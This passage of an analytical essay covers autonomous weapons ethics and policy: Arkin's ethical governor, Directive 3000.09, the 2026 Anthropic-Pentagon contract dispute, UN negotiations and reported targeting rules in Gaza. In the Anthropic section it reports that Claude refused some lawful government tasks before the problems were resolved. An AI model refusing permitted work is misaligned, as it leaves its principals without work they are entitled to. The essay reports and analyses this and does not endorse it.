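This is the most serious objection to the prototype as a safeguard for civilians. Sharkey overstates it slightly when he writes that the governor has no inference engine, since the prototype contained a small logic interpreter. But the interpreter could only combine the statements it received, so it processed a false "target identified" in the same way as a true one.

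Arkin accepts that accurate recognition is a major assumption. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he lists distinguishing combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve. He expects robots to get better at it because they can carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and can quickly combine information from many sources.

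Arkin told Weng that the system should operate only in narrow situations, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper, and in high-intensity war between states rather than counter-insurgency. *Robots and respect* endorses the suggestion that restricting use to narrow domains could make it much easier to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

Restricting the system to wars between states is sensible, because uniforms and tanks are easier to recognise than insurgents. Building clearance fits this restriction badly, because a family may be hiding in the next room and a robot has a second or two to decide whether the person behind the door is holding a rifle or a child. One of the governor's scenarios also fits poorly with Arkin's later advice, since it came from the war against the Taliban.

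### Scoring proportionality

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to reduce collateral damage by choosing a suitable weapon and aiming it well, which US forces already did with software called "bugsplat". In his hypothetical attack near a school with 200 children, better software reduces the number of children killed from 200 to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, given what the attack would achieve and the harm it would do.

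The governor's search addresses the easy problem, though it may stop at a needlessly destructive weapon. Its damage table addresses the hard one, but people make most of the judgement when they score a target's military necessity and decide how much harm each score allows. Arkin told Weng explicitly that a human being assigns the military necessity of a target.

That is a fair reply to the claim that a machine would be judging the value of lives, but the officer sets the scores before take-off. An officer who gives convoys a score of 2 does not know then that a taxi will be parked beside one of them, or that another will be carrying a missile about to be fired at a city. Sharkey adds that an attack may harm the military effort by turning local people against it, which a score for the target alone does not take into account.

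A better design might show the operator the actual convoy and ask him for a new score. But that would require a working radio link and enough time for him to think, and when both are available, there is less need for the robot to attack on its own.

### Comparison with human soldiers

Arkin expects robots to behave better than soldiers in war, though not perfectly. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians, and robots do not feel anger.

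The comparison has figures only for soldiers, though, because nobody has measured how often a governed robot would attack the wrong people. The kinds of harm also differ. An armed drone will never kick a prisoner, but a single classification error could kill everybody in a house. Sharkey concludes from the survey that armies should instead spend the money on better ethical training and closer monitoring of soldiers.

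*Robots and respect* argues that the standard itself relies on a controversial and essentially consequentialist moral framework, one that judges actions by their results. Under that framework, a robot that kills fewer civilians than a soldier would is an improvement, but this does not answer the objection that a machine should never decide to kill a person. In Arkin's survey, 66% of respondents wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, so merely equalling soldiers would not satisfy them either.

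### Thermostats and guilt

Some critics object to calling the software ethical. Sharkey compares it to a thermostat in a care home whose owner used to let the residents freeze to save money. A court makes the owner install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. The device protects the residents, but nobody would call it ethical, because people made the moral decision when they had it installed.

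*Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* uses Arkin's architecture to illustrate a kind of autonomy that falls short of moral autonomy. According to the paper, a fully autonomous agent also needs its own motivational component.

Arkin's definition is less demanding. He told Weng that an ethical robot can comply with human ethical and social norms, including law. A robot can meet that definition without understanding why killing prisoners is wrong. Much of this dispute is therefore about what "ethical" means. If the governor prevents a robot from killing a prisoner, the software's lack of a conscience does not leave the prisoner worse off.

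Names can still cause practical harm if a minister or general takes them literally. Sharkey's clearest example is another part of Arkin's architecture, the ethical adaptor, which contains a number called guilt. It rises when the robot learns of a violation, and once it passes a maximum, the robot may no longer use lethal force. Sharkey thinks "weapons disabler" would be a more accurate name.

A cut-out of this kind is useful, whatever it is called. In Arkin's example, a weapon causes more destruction than the robot predicted. The adaptor then makes the robot less likely to fire in similar circumstances, and eventually stops it from attacking at all. This could prevent a faulty damage estimate from causing the same disaster repeatedly. But the adaptor can react only to harm that somebody reports or a sensor detects, so if nobody counts the bodies under a collapsed building, the guilt value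 stays at zero and the robot continues as before.

### Responsibility and learning machines

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because someone must be responsible for a war crime, and blaming the commander for what such a machine did would be unjust. Arkin and colleagues reply that the responsibility advisor solves this problem by making people accept responsibility explicitly before the robot sets out.

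A signature records who accepted responsibility but does not give that person control over the robot. Even an operator who read every rule carefully may have been unable to predict that the camera would mistake a crutch for a rifle. Sharkey notes that the fault might lie with the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who approved the robot.

Andreas Matthias had described a similar problem in 2004, which he called the responsibility gap. If a machine keeps learning, its operator cannot predict what it will do, and it seems unfair to hold the operator responsible. Arkin and colleagues answer by keeping this kind of learning out of the governor. Its rules are symbols that people can read and correct, a safeguard that Matthias recognised. The adaptor may change the rules between missions, but the operator must see the changes first, and nothing learned during a mission takes effect until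 the mission is over. Arkin told Weng that his team had left machine learning out of the military system because they feared a robot would start to generalise its targets.

The governor's use of its rules is much easier to explain than the behavior of the robot as a whole. Modern image recognition learns from examples, so the label "combatant" is likely to come from a component whose reasoning nobody can read. The governor can report that it allowed an attack because the target was a combatant in a permitted zone, but not why the target was classified as a combatant, which is probably what an investigator would most want to know.

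In Google DeepMind's 2025 tests, a language model judged actions against a written constitution without anyone translating the rules into logic. This avoids the work of coding each rule and may handle unexpected situations better. However, the component applying the rules is itself a learned system, so being able to read the constitution no longer guarantees that people can understand how a decision was made.

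### Mission orders that a computer can check

Even hand-written rules can contain mistakes, and someone has to translate legal language into a form software can use. Arkin and colleagues place heavy responsibility on the people who write and translate the rules, and call for testing and verification before deployment. Fleischman's *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* examines the ethical governor in terms of software engineering practice, as part of its argument against equipping fully autonomous weapons to kill.

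A group at the Naval Postgraduate School in California and two defence contractors moved much of the checking to before the mission. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes mission orders that both a commander and a computer can read. The approach grew out of years of work on robot control, including sea trials of underwater vehicles.

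They divide a robot's control into three levels, modelled on a ship's crew. The lowest level carries out simple commands such as "left rudder 30 degrees". The middle level handles tasks such as searching an area, and the highest level directs the mission as a captain would. Most ethical rules apply at the highest level.

A mission is a chart of goals connected by arrows. Each goal can end in one of three ways:

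- It succeeds, and the robot goes on to the next goal.
- It fails beyond recovery, and the robot may abandon the mission.
- The robot recognises that continuing would break an ethical constraint, and it switches to a different goal.

The separate branch for constraints matters because violating a constraint often calls for a different response from an equipment failure. An underwater robot that finds a diver in its path while searching for mines might need to stop and contact its operator, whereas a robot with a broken sonar should go home. A constraint can also require a robot to consult a commander before using lethal force.

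Before launch, software translates the chart into formal logic. It can then check that the robot can complete the goals, that no route through the chart breaks a constraint, and that at least one route could achieve the mission. The last check is useful because a robot that never left harbour would satisfy every prohibition. If a mission contains loops, the designers add time limits so that it must end.

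The naval system could catch an error that Arkin's governor might miss. Suppose the orders forbid using explosives near fishing boats, but the robot can't recognise a fishing boat. A governor that treats missing evidence as false would never apply the prohibition. In the naval system, the mission description states which constraints each vehicle can identify, so the software could reject the mission before launch.

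The proofs depend on those descriptions being true. Brutzman and colleagues assume that the robot can recognise when it is about to break a constraint, and that the mission plan has already settled any conflict between priorities. The conditions for success, failure and an imminent breach are described in text and diagrams for commanders and developers, not in the logical model, so a proof cannot show whether coming within 50 metres of a fishing boat counts as a breach.

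The logic language also caused two problems. It allows for facts that nobody has stated, so a rule meant to limit what exists in a mission can instead lead the software to infer an extra object. It also allows two names to refer to the same thing, so the software can conclude that separate parts of a mission are the same. The group was exploring another language that might avoid both problems.

A better language would not make the robot recognise things more reliably. The model records whether a robot can identify a possible breach, but not how often it succeeds. If developers marked two robots as able to recognise fishing boats, both could pass the same check even if one missed four boats in ten and the other missed none.

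## Exceptions in government policy, treaty talks and company contracts

The people who build and buy armed robots must also follow rules, written by research councils, defence departments, treaty conferences and AI companies. Most of these rules have exceptions. Because these rules restrain people rather than a machine, it matters a great deal who decides that an exception applies and which limits still apply when it does.

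### "In the interests of national security"

In September 2010, two public bodies that fund British research, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat on robotics. The participants wrote five principles for people who design, build and use robots, and the councils published them in 2011. Under the first principle, robots "should not be designed solely or primarily to kill or harm humans ...".

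The UK principle protects all humans, but its exception doesn't depend on anything about the person harmed, or even on whether there is a war. Civilians could lose their protection because of what a state wants, whereas under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I they lose it only through something they do. The principle doesn't specify who decides what national security requires, but in practice it would be a government, which is also the most likely customer for the robot.

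The other four principles still apply when the exception does. Under the second, humans are responsible for what robots do, and robots should comply with existing law as far as is practicable. Existing law includes the law of war, so a maker of robot guns could not cite national security to excuse a gun that shoots prisoners. But the councils meant the principles to inform debate, not as hard-and-fast laws, and nobody enforces them.

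The words "solely or primarily" create a second loophole. The maker of a supply robot with a machine gun on its roof could argue that killing is not the robot's main purpose, and would then not need the exception. The councils also published a plainer version for the general public, under which robots should not be designed as weapons except for national security reasons. That version leaves out "solely or primarily", so the armed supply robot would need the exception.

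The roboticist Alan Winfield, one of the drafters, was "not 100% happy with" some details of the principles. A reader commenting on the blog post in which Winfield (2011) announced them objected that the exception allowed anything at all in military robotics. This objection is roughly right about the first principle alone, but it ignores the second. Sharkey (2017) later attacked the first principle at length in *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill*, on ethical, legal and other grounds.

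Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the academics at the drafting were strikingly unanimous that robots' greatest moral hazard was their charisma. People are so eager to identify with machines that a company or government could present a robot as the responsible party. This concern helps explain why the principles are firm about human responsibility but loose about killing.

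Some summaries leave out the national security exception. History of Information's *Ethical principles for Designers, Builders and Users of Robots* ends the first principle at the word "humans", so the councils appear to oppose all robots built to kill. The British Standards Institution's later guidelines on robot ethics, BS 8611, contain the same sentence without an exception, as quoted by Digital Trends. A robot built mainly to kill would break that version even if it served national security.

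### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It sets a design requirement and requires a review, but lets officials waive the review. It does not contain a ban with an exception.

The Department of Defense requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment ...". Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic objects that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate. Suppose one operator approves every target, while another switches on a weapon that searches for radars over 400 square kilometres for six hours. The second operator has also used judgement, about the area, the type of target and the time, but the phrase does not specify whether that is enough.

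A decent argument for keeping the wording flexible is that a single fixed level of judgement would not suit both a ship's gun, which may have ten seconds to stop a missile, and a drone, which may watch a house for an hour. But someone in the department that wants to use the weapon then has to choose the level of judgement for it. The United States reportedly stated in March 2026 that its policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, which fits the directive's wording.

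Other parts of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* are more specific. Operators must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a weapon must have performed adequately under realistic conditions. The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand and that show which actions the system will perform by itself. Such a rule might have improved the altitude display on the *Vincennes*.

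Some systems fall outside the policy altogether. The earlier text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), lists them:

- autonomous systems for cyberspace operations;
- unarmed platforms without a crew;
- unguided munitions;
- munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example by laser or wire;
- mines;
- unexploded ordnance.

Exemptions of this kind are harder to abuse than one for "national security", because anybody can check whether an object is a mine, but they still leave gaps. The policy excludes mines, even though a mine strikes its target without further human action, which is close to the definition of an autonomous weapon. It also excludes unarmed scout robots that find targets for artillery, although their mistakes can kill people.

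Weapons covered by the directive may need a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. This mainly affects highly autonomous weapons that could kill. Breaking Defense reports that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

A waiver removes the review by senior officials, but the law of war and the rules of engagement still apply. This exception is better than the UK one in that it names an official, who can be asked afterwards why the need was urgent. But urgent need is a weak condition, since almost any need is urgent in a war. Urgency is also a poor reason to skip a review, because forces in a hurry are more likely to deploy a weapon before its crew and equipment are ready, as happened with the Patriot battery in Kuwait.

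It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained anyone. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense suggests that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review or officials had waived the review for any that did. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the loopholes that the 2023 revision kept.

### The directive in late 2026

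In June 2026, President Trump told the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum from the same month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 directive may no longer be the latest version.

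The department's thinking had already begun to change. In April it approved, without announcing it, a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official guide to how US forces choose what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which also carries Bloomberg's reporting, quotes a chapter on the future that describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but doesn't supply any.

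A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official was describing current practice. The statement is accurate only if "AI" is read narrowly, since the Phalanx gun has selected and fired at missiles by itself for decades. It also does not bind anyone in the future, because it describes current practice and does not set a rule.

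Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the Pentagon should update its definitions. Defense Secretary Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo set near-term deadlines for finalizing the plan.

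### Anthropic's ban and the Pentagon's "all lawful uses"

In 2026, a company's contract terms on autonomous weapons became heavily contested in the United States. Anthropic, an AI company, supplied the Pentagon with its language model Claude. According to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

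Claude could still be used for much military work. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations among the permitted uses. The ban on autonomous warfare had no exception for national security or urgent need, but its scope was uncertain because "autonomous" needs a definition. If Claude suggests 60 targets an hour and an officer approves each one after a minute, a person makes every decision but may not make it well.

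In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Defense Department to put an "any lawful use" term into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept such a term. Anthropic refused the day before the deadline. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

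A contract that permits "all lawful uses" sets no limit on use except the law. It allows an autonomous weapon unless a law forbids it, and the department's own lawyers are the first to decide whether one does. Distinction and proportionality still apply, but the supplier loses its say over legal uses it considers too dangerous.

Each side had a reasonable argument. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Anthropic maintained that current AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. This argument supports a ban only while models remain unreliable, and someone would have to decide what test a model must pass before the ban ends.

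The Pentagon replied that commanders could not depend on software that might refuse a lawful task. Claude had already refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic later resolved those problems.

The refusals differ somewhat from the contractual ban. A contract clause restrains the customer, and the software keeps running even if the customer breaks the clause. A model trained to refuse might stop in the middle of an operation. A commander has good reason to fear that, but the fear is not in itself an objection to a written promise not to build autonomous weapons with Claude. Anthropic used both methods, which made them easy to confuse.

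### The court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled for the company in one case, which involved a law on risks from an "adversary". The judge also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way by two votes to one. The law at issue applies to "any person" who might manipulate a product's design or operation. Anthropic argued that Congress meant sabotage and similar acts, but the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was itself manipulation. *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge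 Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it doesn't ban Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government. The court did not decide whether AI is fit to control weapons, so the ruling isn't evidence against Anthropic's argument about reliability. It does show that a supplier can lose a customer by limiting how its product is used.

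Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request in a brief. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes their warning that no company could promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to such a designation.

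On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small basis for a forecast.

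### A limit that follows the policy

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly bars the use of the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or policy requires human control.

The ban in this clause applies only if a law or policy requires human control of the weapon in question. Directive 3000.09 requires a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment". Whether that amounts to requiring human control is debatable, so the clause may have covered little from the start.

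The table shows how the three kinds of wording would respond to two imaginary changes in the rules.

| Contract wording | The Pentagon drops its human judgement requirement | Congress requires a person to approve each target |
|---|---|---|
| No lethal autonomous warfare (Anthropic) | The ban stays the same | The ban stays the same |
| No independent direction where law or policy requires human control (OpenAI, as reported) | The ban shrinks, perhaps to nothing | The ban covers every target |
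| All lawful uses (Pentagon) | No change, because the policy was not a law | Attacks without approval fall outside the permission |

In the first case, the Pentagon could change the limit on itself by changing its own directive, without renegotiating OpenAI's contract or even telling the company. This is a practical concern because the June memorandum orders a new policy on autonomy.

OpenAI's wording gives slightly more protection than "all lawful uses", because breaking the policy also breaks the contract while the policy is in force. A contract can preserve that protection by referring to the policy as it stood on a particular date, so that later revisions don't count. If OpenAI's agreement does this, its limit would still apply if the directive were weakened.

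The best argument for tying a limit to law and policy is that governments, unlike companies, answer to voters. Under Anthropic's wording, a private firm decides which lawful weapons a country's armed forces may build with its software. A firm that can set such a limit can also drop it when a large contract is at stake, and Anthropic had already loosened some of its terms. But voters can only judge a policy they know about, and the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine without publishing it.

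### What the September draft leaves out

International negotiators have been trying to write limits that no government could change alone. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others.

A group of government experts finished three years of work on autonomous weapons in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Their text describes the weapons it covers, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it:

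- The final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons. A state could then argue that the rules begin only when it uses a weapon, after it has spent years building one.
- It covers only the law of war, where earlier drafts covered all international law. Human rights law also applies in peacetime, so a robot guarding a border might fall outside the text as long as there is no armed conflict.
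- It leaves out ethical considerations, on which much of the case against letting machines kill people rests.
- It no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. These are what a commander needs in order to foresee a weapon's effects, and an investigator in order to find out what went wrong.

The restriction that remains depends on the words "cannot comply". Most weapons can be used lawfully in some setting. A weapon that attacks anything warm may be lawful against a tank column in an empty desert but plainly unlawful in a town. A state that can describe one setting in which its weapon complies can claim that the restriction doesn't cover that weapon. States normally make this judgement about their own weapons, and the duty of distinction already binds them. The restriction therefore adds little unless it also limits where, when and against what a state may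 use the weapon.

### The October vote

On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) gives the results of two earlier General Assembly votes.

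| Vote | What the resolution did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Requested a report | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | Set up informal consultations | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| October 2026 (First Committee) | Called for negotiations | 163 | 5 | 9 |

In 2024, supporters left a call for treaty negotiations out of the resolution because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed one. The 2026 resolution went much further by calling for negotiations, and 163 states voted for it, three fewer than in 2024. This suggests that support has become firmer.

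The vote could not settle the matter because the weapons convention works by consensus. By September, 70 of its 128 members supported negotiating a binding treaty. China's position is especially hard to interpret. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* quotes a French researcher, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, as saying that China favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". This is itself an exception clause, and China decides when the condition is met.

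### Arguments for and against binding limits

Supporters of a treaty argue that users of autonomous weapons may not know which target a weapon will strike, or when or where. The ICRC warns that this makes it hard to comply with the rules that protect civilians. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the assessments the law requires, and fears that unless states prohibit weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals will get them. Criminals would ignore a treaty, but they would have fewer weapons to buy or steal if armies and manufacturers did not produce them.

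The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* observes that states that already have the technology are reluctant to accept limits on it. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine gives a more respectable reason for this reluctance, which is that adversaries' progress may force the United States to adopt fully autonomous systems. A treaty would address that worry only if the adversaries joined and complied. Compliance could be harder to verify than it is for missile silos, which inspectors can count, because a single software setting may be the only difference between a drone that needs human approval to fire and one that doesn't.

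The law of war already covers these weapons, as opponents can also point out, and it would still apply if a treaty failed. But states have disagreed for more than ten years about how much human control it requires.

### What the Geneva conference agreed

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. The ICRC and campaigners wanted a treaty negotiated within a year. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

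The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that this could include a binding protocol. The mandate uses "develop" rather than "negotiate" because some delegations had objected to the latter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

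The choice of verb lets every state agree without giving up its position. Governments that want a treaty can treat the two years as preparation for one, while those that want voluntary guidelines have promised nothing more. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described the outcome as "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026).

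Nakamitsu's reading is fair but incomplete. The members had never before agreed to draw up an instrument on these weapons, but they still decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia both opposed a binding agreement in Geneva. If either still objects in late 2028, it can keep the instrument voluntary.

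## What the rules have meant for targeting and civilian deaths

Whether a military's rules protect a particular person depends mostly on four settings: whom it classes as a target, how certain it must be that a person is one, how many bystanders it may kill in attacking a target, and how much time someone has to object. Arkin's prototype stored the first three as data. Armed forces at war have equivalents of all four, and journalists have reported in unusual detail on those that Israel used in Gaza.

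### Who goes on the list

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described a targeting system called Lavender, citing unnamed intelligence officers. According to *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024), the officers said Lavender had learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad members from photos, phone data and social media connections, then given almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list had as many as 37,000 names.

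On this account, the training examples and the cut-off score determined who was on the list, rather than the rule "attack members of armed groups". The examples reportedly included some civil defence workers, so the system may have learned to treat a rescue worker's contacts as signs of a fighter. If an officer lowered the cut-off score from, say, 80 to 70, many more people would become targets without having done anything new.

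The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. In a statement to the Guardian, they called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. Analysts must check independently that each target meets the legal definition.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the statement describes what directives require and the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile them. But the accounts directly contradict each other on whether Lavender scored people, and this remains unresolved.

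In December 2024 the New York Times published a larger investigation, based on dozens of military documents and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and other sources. Ynet's summary of it, *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, describes Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which fits the army's account. But six officers said the databases were sometimes out of date, which made the army more likely to mistake a civilian for a militant. A man who bought a used phone from a fighter could be in danger whether Lavender is a database or a predictor.

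### How certain the army had to be

The officers told +972 that the army knew Lavender was only 90% accurate. If that means nine in ten people on the list were militants, a list of 37,000 had about 3,700 wrong names. The figure can't mean that Lavender wrongly flagged 10% of everyone it scored, because Gaza had about 2.3 million people and the list would have had well over 200,000 names.

These would be names listed by mistake and can't be counted as deaths, because the figure doesn't show how many of the listed people Israel attacked. It is also unclear how the figure was measured. If officers checked a sample against intelligence already used to produce the scores, the true error rate could be higher.

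Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It concluded that using them risked violating the law on distinction. The finding about faulty data supports the officers' general complaint, but not the 90% figure.

The law of war sets no percentage of certainty, so an army could defend acting on 90% certainty about one man whom an analyst had investigated. 90% is much harder to defend as a standard for a whole list if officers accept each name because the list is 90% accurate, since they are then relying on the software's overall accuracy instead of making a judgement about each man.

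### How many civilians each strike could put at risk

The officers also told +972 that the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior fighter. The New York Times found that an order issued at 1 pm on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack on Israel, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. In earlier operations, officers usually approved a strike only if they expected no civilian casualties. They sometimes accepted up to five, and rarely ten or more.

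According to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, the looser rules allowed the army to attack rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of waiting until they were alone outside. On a few occasions, senior commanders approved strikes that they knew would put about 100 civilians at risk.

The evidence that the limits rose is strong. Two investigations reported nearly the same number, and the army confirmed to the New York Times that its rules for approving strikes had changed after 7 October. The army did not accept that the new rules were unlawful. In its earlier statement, it said commanders assess each strike individually and do not attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive. An officer told the newspaper that the army had believed Israel faced an existential threat and had to carry out thousands of strikes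 quickly.

One case shows what the change could mean for a family. In 2014 the army wanted to bomb the house of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It phoned the neighbours and gave a "roof knock", a warning it used before bombing buildings. Everybody left, including al-Najjar, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023 the army gave no warning before it bombed a house he was visiting, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby.

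The 2014 precautions spared the family but let the target escape. An army that ranked killing him above everything else would consider that a failure. The law of war requires commanders to weigh the value of killing a target against the harm to civilians, rather than rank one above the other, and killing al-Najjar was worth more to Israel than killing the junior fighters to whom the limit of 20 also applied.

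How well a limit protects civilians also depends on how accurately the army counts them. According to the New York Times, officers often estimated the number of civilians from phone use across a broad area instead of watching the building. Suppose a block of flats normally houses 40 people and phone activity in the district has fallen to a quarter of its usual level. The estimate would be 10 people, which puts the strike within the limit. But all 40 could still be there if their phones have run out of power.

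### The daily limit

On the night of 8 October, another order limited the number of civilians that strikes on Gaza could endanger to a total of 500 a day. The army removed this limit two days later, and officers could then approve any number of strikes they considered lawful.

The cap of 500 civilians at risk per day would have been a severe restriction, allowing only 25 strikes a day at 20 civilians each. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports more than 22,000 targets by mid-December, an average of over 300 a day. At that rate, staying under the cap would have meant putting an average of fewer than two civilians at risk per target.

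Army sources told the New York Times that the cap was a precaution meant to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Military Academy, thought mid-level officers might have read it as a quota. Both could be right, since officers who are judged by how many strikes they produce may treat a limit as a quota. But removing the cap eliminated the only one of these limits that counted deaths across strikes.

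The conflict monitor Airwars provides the best outside check on what followed. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* records 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as Airwars had found in any comparable period anywhere. The figure fits a permissive limit well, but it counts everyone killed, not only civilians. Israel also dropped far more bombs than are dropped in most campaigns, so some of the increase would have happened under the old limits.

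From November 2023, the army halved the number of civilians it would put at risk in attacks on low-level targets, but the limits stayed much looser than before the war.

### American casualty cut-offs

US forces used a similar number, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. A 2017 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times describes it as the number of innocent people each command may kill incidentally. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* defines it more precisely as the number of likely civilian deaths at which a strike needs approval from a more senior commander.

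The cut-off differs from Arkin's table, in which too much expected harm blocks the attack altogether. With a cut-off of 30, a strike that would kill 40 people goes to somebody with more authority, who can still approve it. How much protection this provides depends on whether that person ever refuses.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed higher clearance for strikes expected to kill 30 or more civilians. A US Air Force general reported that they asked for it at least 50 times and that nobody refused, according to a book by the journalist Andrew Cockburn cited in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*.

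The check may have had some effect even though every request was approved. Commanders may have sent up only their strongest cases, and the count would not include strikes that officers dropped because they didn't want to ask. Still, Cockburn calls the approvals "pretty much pro forma", and it is hard to identify anyone the check saved.

| Forces and period | Reported figure | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
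| US, Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Needed higher clearance at or above this |
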